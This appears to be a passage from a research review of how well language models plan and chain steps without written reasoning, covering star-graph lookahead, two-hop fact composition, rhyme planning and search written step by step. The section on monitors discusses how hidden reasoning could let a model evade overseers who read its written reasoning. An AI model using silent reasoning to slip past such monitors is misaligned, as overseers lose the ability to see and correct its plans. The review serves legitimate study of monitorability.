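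Fine-tuning was also short. The Qwen models were trained on each graph once, which is 250 to about 310 updates at the listed batch sizes. Trainin and colleagues saw accuracy on similar graphs stay flat for a long time before it rose again, and a run of 300 updates would have ended well before that rise. But Frydenlund's small transformers were still at chance at a lookahead of 4 after 100 million examples. I read the ceilings as what models reach with modest training, and it remains open how far much longer training would raise them.

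### Finding the procedure and carrying it out

The most surprising result is that some models could handle longer branches than they had trained on. Xu and colleagues tested each model's version trained on the hardest graphs it had mastered, using lookaheads of three to ten steps and no further training. Qwen3-32B, trained on five steps, stayed above chance up to eight, even though models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never rose above chance. The paper gives eight as the overall maximum, but a sentence in its results puts GPT-4o four steps beyond its training, which would be nine.

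The best training set for a lookahead of 8 had a lookahead of 5. Both need the same lookup, repeated seven times for 8 and four times for 5, and a model that has learned to repeat it four times can sometimes go on to seven. If it starts with graphs that need seven, it gets no credit until all seven work. Discovering a procedure is different from executing it, because training directly on the longer graphs failed to find one that the network could at least partly carry out.

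"Above chance" is a modest standard here, though. Skill fell with each added step, and Qwen2.5-7B did not get beyond its training depth at all. In 95% of its errors, it named a node on the correct branch but did not trace far enough back. With a lookahead of 7, for example, the model needs six lookups, and if it stops after four, it will name the third node of the correct branch. Such errors can push skill below zero even though the model has found the right branch, because naming a random neighbour of the centre would have scored better. Larger models made proportionally fewer of these errors. Xu and colleagues suspect that larger models learn several strategies at once, but did not test this.

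The small transformer also seems to work backwards. When it succeeded with three or more branches, its attention focused on the correct branch, and in the clearest cases moved from the goal in the early layers towards the centre in later ones. When it failed, its attention spread evenly over the branches. With two branches, its attention showed no pattern even when it succeeded, perhaps because a model can follow one branch and pick the other if the first misses the goal. This evidence is only suggestive because Xu and colleagues, unlike Saparov and colleagues, did not alter the attention weights to see whether the answers changed.

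### Twenty steps in twenty updates

As a control, Xu and colleagues trained the models to write the route backwards from the goal, one node at a time, until they reached the answer. All the pretrained models learned this within about 20 updates and were nearly perfect even at a lookahead of 20, the longest tried. The small transformer also solved most graphs, but it never learned some of the wider ones, such as those with ten branches and a lookahead of 20.

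They conclude that the main obstacle is finding the procedure. The control alone can't establish that, because it changes several things at once. The prompt describes the backtracking method, the training data show every intermediate node, and the model can read the nodes it has already written. Writing out the nodes makes the procedure easier to execute as well as to find, since each new node takes only one lookup.

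A second experiment better separates what a model can represent from what it learns. Xu and colleagues first trained the small transformer to write out the full route, then removed nodes one by one, starting from the goal, until it had to give the answer at once. With two branches, it could then look six steps ahead perfectly, twice as far as when it had trained on answers alone. It still had eight layers and a width of 128, so it had already been able to represent the longer computation. But with three or more branches it still failed beyond three steps, and with two branches it got every answer wrong at seven steps.

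Pretrained models show the same gap more clearly. Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* that smaller Qwen3 models trained on the final answer again managed only two or three steps (lookaheads of 3 and 4 by Xu and colleagues' count), while those supervised on the intermediate steps managed at least five times as many. The limit therefore comes from the training method, since the same kind of network can look much further ahead.

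### Why mixed training gets further

This also helps explain why the tiny transformers that Saparov and colleagues trained on balanced graphs could search far deeper than GPT-4o could here. Xu and colleagues report that those transformers could search 15 or more steps ahead with nearly perfect accuracy. The training data for those models included every lookahead depth from the shallowest up, so a model could learn one lookup on the easy graphs, add a second to get some of the next ones right, and continue from there. In the fixed-depth experiments, a model had to find the whole chain at once.

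I find this explanation convincing, but Xu and colleagues did not train any model on a mixture, so the evidence for it comes from comparing different studies. Saparov and colleagues' models also read the graph in both directions and saw 883 million fresh examples, whereas the small transformer here saw the same 100,000 graphs 500 times. The best support comes from Frydenlund, whose autoregressive models learned small path-star graphs once the training data mixed paths of different lengths, and from Yao and colleagues, who needed far fewer four-hop questions after starting with two- and three-hop ones.

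LLaMA 7B solved every path puzzle that Ye and colleagues gave it, including those with the longest planning distance, 5. Those puzzles take four lookups, the same as a lookahead of 5, but Qwen2.5-7B, a newer model of about the same size, stopped at a lookahead of 3. The most likely reason is again the mixture of distances. The path puzzles covered every distance from 0 to 5, so LLaMA could have built up the search from the short ones.

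Neither study tests this inference, and the studies also differ in other ways. LLaMA trained on 50,000 puzzles instead of 10,000, never had more than two branches to choose from, and wrote out the whole route. A mixture is also not enough by itself, since Ye and colleagues' small network trained on the same 50,000 puzzles and performed at chance from distance 2 onwards. An experiment that needs little compute could settle the question by fine-tuning one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on graphs with a lookahead of 5 only and another copy on equally many graphs with lookaheads from 2 to 5.

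### One puzzle, and newer models

Star graphs are an extreme case. Xu and colleagues chose them because they offer no hints, whereas a proof or program usually contains plenty of local evidence that a step is going in the right direction. Training on proofs and programs may therefore teach models to perform longer hidden computations than training on star graphs does. Such training data also normally mixes easy and hard problems, so a limit measured at one fixed depth is a poor guide to what a model can learn from a varied corpus.

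The study also predates the strongest current models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and it does much better than its predecessors on other tests that rule out written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that it scored 100% on a lookup task with chains of up to ten hops, on which GPT-5.5 scored 63%. That task may allow more shortcuts than a star graph does, so I would not treat ten hops as a lookahead of ten. But the result makes it risky to assume that GPT-5.4's limit still holds for newer models.

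Chains of remembered facts show a smaller gain. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* describes an informal test in which one question asked the model to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade as the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube instead of naming it, Astra fell to 70% and Sol to 0%. When it also described the Danube, as the longest river flowing through Albert Einstein's birth city, Astra fell to 20%. Based on 24 prompts, the post estimates the limit at roughly four or five hops for Astra and two or three for Sol.

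It isn't clear that scale caused the improvement. 机器之心's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链* relays a press report that Astra is a looped transformer. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is at most twice as deep as in GPT-4. If both are right, a modest increase in depth accompanied a large increase in hidden reasoning. This may be because a looped model gets another chance to retrieve stored facts on each pass, as the informal test also suggests.

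In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models more broadly, on 43 benchmarks without written reasoning. They measured the difficulty of problems by how long they take a person. GPT-5.5 solved about half of the three-minute problems, and the length of problem that frontier models solve half the time had doubled roughly every year since 2019. The estimate for Astra ranges from 8 minutes to an hour because Astra solved ten of the benchmarks almost completely, and the estimate had to rely on the assumption that it would fail on a set of longer, hypothetical ones.

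The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar jump in mathematics. Without writing steps, Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models reached about 6 minutes at most, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). These times do not measure how many steps a model can chain together, because a problem can take a person a long time without requiring many dependent steps. A model may do much of the work in parallel or recall a result that the student has to derive.

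### Can a monitor rely on the limit?

Developers often check what a model is doing by having another model read its written reasoning. Xu and colleagues infer that this check has some margin of safety if similar limits on planning hold outside star graphs. A model that can't plan many steps ahead without writing them out would have to write down a complicated plan, where a monitor could see it.

The margin looks smaller now than it did in April. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, though the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Supervising the intermediate steps takes a model well past the ceiling, so a monitor can rely on that ceiling only for models that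 did not learn in training to do those steps silently.

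## Do larger pretrained models combine facts and plan ahead better in ordinary language?

In a star graph task, the prompt contains every fact and no hint of the answer. Ordinary language differs in both respects. To name the mother of the singer of "Superstition", a model has to retrieve facts from its weights, and it may have read the answer in training. To finish a rhyming couplet, it needs a last word that fits both the rhyme and the rest of the line, but the word it has to rhyme with is already in the text. Tests of pretrained models on both kinds of task suggest that size helps with some parts much more than others.

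### The first hop and the second

Models often state two facts correctly when asked about each but fail to combine them. Press and colleagues named this the compositionality gap in 2023, according to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026). Karmim and colleagues cite that 2023 work as evidence that the gap persists in models of up to 175 billion parameters.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tried to find out which of the two hops fails. They gave 45,595 prompts, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", to LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The person who links the two facts, here Stevie Wonder, is called the bridge entity.

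To measure the first hop, they took the model's internal vector at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and converted it into probabilities for the next token. They counted the first hop as present if the start of Stevie Wonder's name was more likely than in the same prompt with "Thriller" as the song. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this happened in up to 71% of prompts, compared with 50% expected by chance, and the share rose with model size.

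To measure the second hop, they artificially strengthened the model's recall of Stevie Wonder and checked whether its answer moved closer to the one it gives for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened in about 60% of cases, again compared with 50% by chance, and larger models did no better.

Both hops appeared together in about 40% of prompts, roughly the rate expected if they were independent (0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42). But the rate varied widely by question type. For up to 23% of the types, evidence of two-hop reasoning appeared in more than 80% of prompts.

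Meta trained all three LLaMA-2 models on about the same amount of text, so the improvement in the first hop probably comes from size. The lack of improvement in the second hop is harder to interpret, because Yang and colleagues measured whether one particular pathway influenced the answer, not whether the answer was right. They say the models' true ability may be greater.

*Hopping Too Late* (2024) found that models resolve the first hop at the end of the description, pass the result (the bridge entity) to the last token of the question, and resolve the second hop there. If the bridge entity emerges too late, the layers that hold the second fact may already have run.

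### Right answers without combining anything

A model can also get better at two-hop questions without getting better at combining facts. For example, many pages about the song "Imagine" mention Yoko Ono, so a model could answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" by connecting the song with Ono, without identifying John Lennon. Larger models memorise more, so they would probably do better on such questions even if they combined facts no better than small ones.

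Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, excluded this shortcut by teaching models invented facts. One training document might say that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in the city of Showing. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on 693 such pairs of facts, wording each question in 30 ways. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered both directly and step by step. They then tested the models on the two-hop questions for the other 243 pairs.

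The models recalled the single facts and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the steps, but all four stayed at chance when they had to answer immediately. For the two models whose loss the researchers could measure, the loss on the correct city was nearly the same as on a city chosen at random from the other answers, so there was no partial progress that the accuracy score missed.

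Balesni and colleagues then tried to improve Llama 3's results by controlling where it stored the facts. They trained the first fact of each pair into the lower layers and the second into later ones, so that the second lookup could follow the first. The loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance. This isn't so surprising. If storage order were the only problem, about half of the pairs should have been in the right order by luck, and the original models would have scored around 50%. They also tried rewarding the model during training for representing the bridge person internally, but that did not work either.

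The models succeeded when both facts appeared in the same training document or the same prompt. They could also combine two separately learned facts if one of them was real. After learning that an invented person, Kevin, has Python as his favourite programming language, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite programming language. No pretraining document could have connected Kevin with Python's creator, so this is good evidence that the model combined the facts itself. Balesni and colleagues leave open how the ability changes with model size.

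A likely reason for the difference is that the real fact appeared in thousands of training contexts, including some that refer to Python only indirectly, while Hay's birthplace appeared only in plain statements about Hay.

### Which facts has the model seen combined?

In experiments published in June 2026, Karmim and colleagues tested this more directly by controlling everything the models read. They invented 100,000 people, each with six attributes, including a birthday and a university, plus one closest friend and one enemy. Everyone had a plain biography in the pretraining text, and some people also appeared in two-hop statements. The researchers trained GPT-2 models from scratch on this text, then fine-tuned them on two-hop questions about three-quarters of the people who had appeared in two-hop statements.

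Accuracy on new two-hop questions, in percent, depended on what those statements looked like:

| Two-hop statements in pretraining | People who appeared in them | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that name the friend | 2 | 2 |
| Sentences that leave the friend out | 54 | 1 |
| Both kinds, also written as structured data | 76 | 1 |

The result in the middle row may come partly from memory, although it looks like the more natural success. A sentence that gives the birthday of "Zinedine's closest friend" without naming the friend states the combined fact outright, so the model may just store it. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learned associations for particular people rather than a general way of combining facts. Three-hop accuracy stayed at 1% or 2% even for people in the first group, which supports this explanation.

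Larger models did no better on the second group. In the basic setup without two-hop statements, models with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters all scored 1% on the group's two-hop questions and at least 93% on the single facts. Karmim and colleagues conclude that models need exposure to combinations in pretraining, and that no number of parameters can replace it.

This conclusion seems too strong for large pretrained models. Kevin had never appeared in a combination during pretraining, but Python had, which suggests that exposure matters mainly for the second fact. In Karmim and colleagues' experiment, people in the second group had friends and enemies only within that group, so neither fact in questions about them had ever been part of a combination. The experiment therefore can't show which of the two facts needed that exposure. The models that Venuto and Venuto trained from scratch also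 suggest that exposure matters for the second fact, since they learned to use a withheld fact in the second hop once it had appeared in that position.

If this is right, more pretraining text helps partly because more facts appear in more kinds of sentences. A fact that appears in only a few plain statements would stay hard for a model of any size to combine with other facts.

### Chains that no document contains

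Real facts can also give a clean test if people are unlikely to have written about them together. A benchmark from January 2026 links such facts through arbitrary numbers. One two-hop question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. The model has to retrieve 43, then the winner for 1943. A three-hop question asks for the state flower of the nth US state to join the union, where n is Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod.

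The benchmark's design keeps the score from always guessing the commonest answer below 5%. With no written steps, the models scored as follows, in percent:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. If Gemini 3 Pro had lost the same proportion of its accuracy with the fourth hop as with the third, it would still have scored about 19%. The actual drop was sharper, which suggests there may be a limit on the number of lookups, though the four-hop questions could also involve more obscure facts.

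The models did better at adding several remembered numbers than at chaining the same number of lookups. Adding also takes several retrievals, but none needs the result of another, so much of the difficulty of chaining seems to come from each lookup depending on the one before it.

The scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 depend on adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. These numbers contain no information about the answer but give the model more positions at which to compute. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%, so a low score with a bare prompt can understate a model's ability. Gemini 3 Pro's scores may also overstate what it can do without reasoning, because it has no setting that turns reasoning off. The test suppressed reasoning by starting the model's answer for it and counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong, but some hidden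 reasoning could still have occurred.

How well a model knows the facts also matters. On a selection of better-known facts, Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31% to 52%, as one would expect if frequent facts are easier to combine. But Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 60% to 53%, possibly because the prompt had changed.

In another question from the informal comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with the newer GPT-6 Astra, the models had to identify a country from its flag, then its national drink, the grain used to brew it, and a famous physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters. Astra was right in all 20 attempts and Sol in one.

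### Facts in the prompt

As expected, large models are better at looking facts up in the prompt than at recalling them. When the January benchmark supplied a table of all the possible answers for each hop, and repeated the tables and the question, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. Without the tables, it had done worse than the older Opus 4.

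Smaller models can fail to combine two facts even in ordinary language. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes what may be the simplest test of this. The prompt gives the birth years of three people and then, for each of three others, names one of the first three who was born in the same year. The model has to complete a sentence giving the birth year of someone in the second group. Models with 8 billion parameters, pretrained on a trillion tokens of general text, did not reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing, although they answered the one-hop version almost perfectly. Any advantage over guessing mostly disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

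Balesni and colleagues did get correct two-hop answers from facts in a single prompt, but they used finished chat models, which had had much more training. So models seem to learn this skill late in pretraining or after it, and having 8 billion parameters does not guarantee it.

### What counts as planning a word

Writing raises a related problem, because a word sometimes has to suit a later one. Researchers often look for plans by training a probe to predict a later word from the model's current internal vectors. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) argues that a successful probe is not enough to show planning, because a probe could easily predict the later output of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which requires no plan.

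They instead require the model to have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word, which they call forward planning. The same representation must also cause the model to write earlier words that prepare for the later one, which they call backward planning.

Suppose a model reads "The capital of Texas" and continues with "is Austin". It may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". That would meet the first condition. But the model would have written "is" whatever the capital was, so the second condition probably fails.

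### "A" or "an"

The choice between "a" and "an" tests backward planning. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an accountant", and it can choose "an" over "a" only if it already represents the word "accountant".

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. All of them nearly always wrote "a" where it was correct, but "a" is also the safer guess because it is much more common. The two smallest models always wrote "a", even where "an" was correct. In those places, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models sometimes wrote "an", and the 14-billion-parameter model did so more than 80% of the time.

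The smaller models failed even though they could work out the word that came later. A similar test begins "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", and the model should continue with "is 1". Models below 14 billion parameters could do the subtraction but wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

The researchers used transcoders to see what happened inside the models. A transcoder is an extra network trained to imitate one part of a layer using many features. Most features are inactive at any moment, so each active one tends to stand for one recognisable concept. In the 14-billion-parameter model, a feature for accounting became active before the article and fed into features that favour "an".

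They then changed these features and watched the output:

- Switching off the planning features made the models worse at choosing "an", and had almost no effect where "a" was correct.
- Multiplying them by five made models choose "an" much more often in cases they had got wrong. This also worked at 4 and 8 billion parameters.
- Strengthening random features did not help.

When Hanna and Ameisen blocked the accountant feature's effect on all other features, most of its influence on "an" disappeared, so the model must be passing the plan through an intermediate step instead of the feature just making "an" more likely by itself. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models seem to have the same mechanism but often fail to activate it. When they got "an" wrong, far fewer planning features were active than when they got it right.

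This is the best evidence that larger models within one family are better at a kind of planning. But the plan covers only a single word, and results were weaker on a Spanish version with "el" and "la".

### Plans across a line of verse

Couplets require a longer plan. Hanna and Ameisen describe a 2025 study of couplets in Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" controlled the rhyme, and changing the planned word also changed the words leading up to it. The model was therefore planning both forward and backward over most of a line.

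Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same kind of planning in Qwen-3 and mostly did not find it. The largest model they tested produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, but it showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. It retrieved the sound it had to match from the end of the first line only when it was near the end of the second. A model can rhyme quite well this way because the word it has to rhyme with is still in the text.

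The researchers tested for planning by weakening the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthening those for another sound. The larger models then rhymed with the new sound about 40% of the time, so the features influence a word several tokens later. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from two versions of the second line, one written with the features altered and one without. They then steered the model towards the new rhyme in both. If the model had been preparing for the new rhyme when it wrote the first version, that version should have made the rhyme more likely, but the model produced it about equally often in both cases.

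In a small minority of couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model had features for a specific upcoming word. One, for "night", was active before the model wrote "in the night". Strengthening such features while the model continued a children's story could make it write a whole phrase leading up to the word, and larger models did this more often. So the models do some planning across a phrase, but little across a line.

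### Where the rhyme is stored and where it is used

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, May 2026) extended the comparison to Gemma-3 and Llama-3 as well as Qwen3, with models of up to 70 billion parameters. It focused on the line break after the first line, where a poet might choose the rhyme. A typical prompt was "She felt a sudden sense of fright," which the model might continue with "and hoped that dawn would end the night."

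They first trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the model's vector at the line break. They compared these with probes at the first token of the second line to check that any success was specific to the line break. In Gemma-3, the line-break probe's advantage grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In the other two families, only the largest model showed a clear advantage. In general text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequency, so models don't routinely encode such information about later words.

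Ma and Rui then tested whether the models used the rhyme information at the line break. While a model was completing one couplet, they replaced its vector at the line break with the vector from a couplet with a different rhyme. This made Gemma-3-27B switch to the other rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. It had almost no effect at any layer in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, even though the probes had found the rhyme there. Those two models changed their rhyme only when the researchers replaced the vector at the last word of the first line, apparently because they were still getting the rhyme from "fright" itself.

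Gemma-3-27B also used that word, but only up to about layer 30, where the information moved to the line break. Five attention heads moved most of it. Changing only the path through those heads gave 57%, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole vector.

The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, with a 95% confidence interval from 48% to 78%, but the contrast with the other models is too large to be noise. Ma and Rui measured whether the last word changed, not whether the model adjusted the words before it to lead up to the change, so the result shows only forward planning by Hanna and Ameisen's definition. It therefore doesn't show that Gemma-3-27B matches Claude 3.5 Haiku.

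The result also shows that a scaling curve based on probes can mislead. In all three families, probes recovered more information about the rhyme from larger models, but only one model, which was not the largest, used that information at the line break.

### Which gains come from size?

The strongest evidence that larger models do better is for recalling the bridge entity and for planning a word or short phrase ahead, because both improved with size within a single family of models. Researchers have found plans that shape a whole line in Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size Anthropic has not published, but not in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters.

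Models have become far better at combining facts from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-6 Astra, but it is much less clear that more parameters are the reason. LLaMA-2 got no better at the second hop between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts, just as Llama 3 8B did. Between generations, developers change the training text, the later tuning and sometimes the architecture as well as the size, and they publish little about any of these. Opus 4.5 was worse at combining facts than Opus 4, although it is the newer model.

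Astra may be the clearest case, because a looped design could itself explain part of the gain. The Information reported that Astra has such a design, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) turned to looped models because ordinary transformers often fail to combine facts they have stored.

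Comparing models within a family removes only some of these differences. Google trained the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 on about seven times as much text as the 1-billion-parameter one, so its use of the line break could come from its size or from the extra text. In *Physics of Language Models*, too, two-hop reasoning began to appear only in the largest runs, which combined 8 billion parameters with a trillion tokens.

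The training method could matter as much as model size or the amount of data. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing does little to encourage planning, because even if a model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies it before the model has to predict "accountant". In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own output, so a wrongly chosen "a" stays in the text and affects what can follow. Recent models have had far more of this training than LLaMA-2 had, so some of what looks like an effect of scale may come from training on their own output.

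## Does writing out the steps remove the limit?

Most of the limits on lookahead so far apply to models that had to answer immediately. The newest models usually reason in writing first, which makes long chains of steps much easier. But the model still has to learn how to search, and it has to write more text as the problem grows.

### A search written out

Here again is the small path-star graph used to explain teacher forcing:

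4,5 / 8,2 / 1,3 / 4,9 / 2,7 / 10,6 / 4,8 / 9,1 / 5,10 — start 4, goal 7

A model that can write before it answers doesn't have to trace the route back from 7 in a single forward pass. It can follow a branch to its end, go back when it gets stuck, and try another. This method is called depth-first search:

| The model writes | How it finds the node |
|---|---|
| 4 | Copy the start |
| 5, 10, 6 | Follow one edge each time |
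| 9 | No edge begins with 6, so go back to 4 and take an untried edge |
| 1, 3 | Follow one edge each time |
| 8 | No edge begins with 3, so go back to 4 again |
| 2, 7 | Follow one edge each time, and stop at the goal |

The model can then answer 8, the node it wrote after going back to 4 for the last time. No single step needs a long hidden computation.

Written reasoning needs fewer layers because each step is shallow, but it can take a great many tokens because there are more steps. On a star graph with *k* branches of L nodes, a search that tries the branches in random order visits (k + 1)/2 × L nodes on average, or 110 nodes for 10 branches of 20 nodes. Working back from the goal visits only about 20. Xu and colleagues used this method to get pretrained models to look twenty steps ahead. Working backward is this efficient only because a single edge leads into each node. If every node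 has two edges leading in and two leading out, the number of possible routes doubles with each step from either end, and there can be about a million routes of 20 steps.

Going back from dead ends is an essential part of writing out the steps. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* gives an example in which a model must prove that Alice can shiver, given that Alice is a mammal. The rules are that mammals have fur, anything with fur sheds, mammals are warm-blooded, and anything warm-blooded can shiver. If the model's first step is "Alice has fur", the step is true but doesn't lead to the conclusion. A model that never goes back has to recognize this before it writes the step, so at each fork it needs as much hidden lookahead as a model that answers at once. When Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers on graphs written as sentences like these, learning went much as it had with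 graphs written as numbers.

This is why Ye and colleagues' autoregressive models failed even though they wrote their answers in several steps. Their training data contained finished routes and sums, with no wrong turns to go back from.

### Training small models to search in writing

Saparov and colleagues tested whether writing out the search steps lets a model handle large graphs. Each example contained a graph and the first part of a correct depth-first search, cut off at a random point, and the model had to predict the next node. They balanced the examples so that short and long backtracks appeared equally often.

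A transformer with only 3 layers learned to search graphs step by step at every graph size tested, so the number of layers needed doesn't seem to grow with the graph. But learning got harder as the graphs grew. One likely reason is that, at a dead end, the model must compare the nodes it has visited with the list of edges to find an untried branch, and a larger graph has more of both.

They then varied the size of the model on graphs of up to 35 nodes. Larger models learned from fewer examples, but each example took more arithmetic, and they needed much more computation in total. Extra size would therefore help someone who has few examples but enough computing power.

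The second method, selection-inference, splits each step in two. The model first selects a visited node that has an unvisited neighbour, and then names that neighbour. Models with 4 layers again had more trouble as the graphs grew. Larger models did not learn the task more easily on graphs of up to 45 nodes.

Saparov and colleagues conclude that writing out the steps doesn't resolve the difficulty with larger graphs. The depth-first results are more encouraging than their conclusion suggests, because the 3-layer model learned every graph size, whereas 8-layer models that had to answer at once almost always failed on the largest graphs. But the model only had to add one step to a correct search, so the test doesn't show how often errors would spoil a complete search or how well the model would recover from them.

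### Routes longer than any in training

*Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that has learned to solve short problems can solve longer ones by repeating the same steps. It used 8-layer transformers trained from scratch to give directions on grid maps with some connections blocked. Given two places, the model writes a list of moves, such as east, east, south, which counts as correct only if it is one of the shortest routes. The model writes no reasoning first and can't undo a move.

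The prompt does not include the map. The model first learned the layouts of all the maps from random walks, then practised finding shortest routes on one of them, which had 2,000 places. It could then find shortest routes on the other maps more than 90% of the time, as long as those routes were no longer than the ones it had practised. So the method it learned did not depend on one map, though it already knew the layouts of the others.

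On longer routes it did much worse, even on the map it had practised on. To find out why, Tong and colleagues cut each long route into two halves, each short enough to be familiar, and asked for the halves separately:

| Length of route | Both halves correct | Whole route correct | Whole route correct when both halves were |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 to 30 moves | 84.6% | 77.4% | 81.1% |
| 31 to 40 moves | 79.6% | 53.0% | 58.9% |

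The halves got only a little harder as the routes got longer, so difficult stretches of map explain little of the drop. Mostly, the model failed to combine pieces it could solve. Tong and colleagues call this recursive instability. Having to write longer sequences than before didn't cause it, since the random walks had been longer than any of the routes.

The model may fail partly because it has trouble planning far enough ahead, not just repeating a method for longer. Asking for the halves separately gives it a halfway point that it would otherwise have to find itself. When asked for the whole route, it has to choose its first moves with the goal further away than in any training example.

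Adding routes of 32 or 34 moves raised accuracy on 30-move routes to nearly 90%, even though the added routes made up only about 1% of the training data. Adding routes of 22 or 24 moves helped only slightly, even at 12% of the data, and adding routes of 80 moves made the model worse. In the curriculum of Yao and colleagues, by contrast, easier questions helped. The difference makes sense if the model here had already learned the method and needed practice applying it to longer routes.

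The most important property of the data for transfer to new maps was coverage, the share of places on the training map that appeared in the questions. Once coverage reached about 64%, accuracy levelled off near 90% for any reasonable variety of start and end points, and extra variety couldn't make up for low coverage. Adding questions also helped more than adding answers to the same questions. With a small budget, one answer per question gave 94% accuracy, while using fewer questions with up to 32 answers each gave 82%.

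Tong and colleagues found the same ranking when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on worked solutions to mathematics problems. In one category, with about 1,000 examples, accuracy rose from 70% to 82% when the examples covered as many combinations of operations as possible. It rose to only 74% with more problems per combination, and to 72% with ten solutions per problem. These models wrote out their reasoning, so writing out the steps does not stop the choice of data from mattering.

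### Planning with and without written reasoning

In July 2026, Men, Jin and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation published *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, a study that controlled both the written reasoning and the data. They trained models from random weights on a crafting game in which the player must combine items from a stock, over several turns, to make a target item. The stock includes useless items, and the recipes are not in the prompt, so the model must learn them in training.

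One group of models learned to name the next action directly, while another learned to reason backwards from the target first. To make a star elixir, for example, the model writes that it needs a ruby matrix and a unicorn matrix and has neither. A ruby matrix requires nymph gel and quartz solution, and nymph gel requires a mithril nugget and sylph thread. The model has the nugget and the thread, so it combines them as its first action. Each sentence of the reasoning involves looking up one recipe or checking the stock once.

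Writing out the reasoning raised the success rate from 89.5% to 98.9% on tasks of 1 to 5 steps, by 39 percentage points on tasks of 6 to 8 steps, and by 46 points on longer ones. Models that answered directly did better early in training on the kind of tasks they were practising, but then levelled off at a lower success rate on new tasks. This is the clearest of these comparisons because the models played the same game and differed in whether they wrote out the steps.

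Even so, models trained only on short tasks could not do long ones. Men and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded:

| Training data | 1–5 steps | 6–8 steps | 9 or more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All short tasks | 93% | 0.8% | 0% |
| The same, plus 5% of the middle tasks | 94% | 52% | 1% |
| All short and middle tasks, plus 5% of the long ones | 91% | 47% | 11% |
| All short and middle tasks, plus half of the long ones | 99% | 90% | 79% |

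These models appear to have used written reasoning too, since the best did far better on long tasks than direct answering could have in the first comparison. A few longer examples made a big difference for the middle tasks. Men and colleagues say they did for long tasks too, but 11% with eight attempts is still poor, and the models needed many more long examples to do well.

Bad examples did even more harm. For some models, half or more of the training examples replaced the reasoning with a single line saying to choose directly from the stock, followed by a poor action. Models trained on four good patterns of reasoning and eight bad ones still solved some short tasks but almost none of the others. Since the bad examples both skip the reasoning and get the action wrong, the experiment can't show which did more damage.

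### Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, including their wrong turns, so it could in principle teach the model to backtrack. In the common method GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model tries each task several times, and training makes the attempts that scored above average more likely. But if every attempt at a task fails, none scores above average, and the model learns nothing from that task.

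Men and colleagues compared GRPO with on-policy distillation, in which a teacher that has mastered the task scores each token of the student's own attempts. They applied both to models that had seen different mixtures of good and bad examples. The average success rates over all task lengths, in percent, were:

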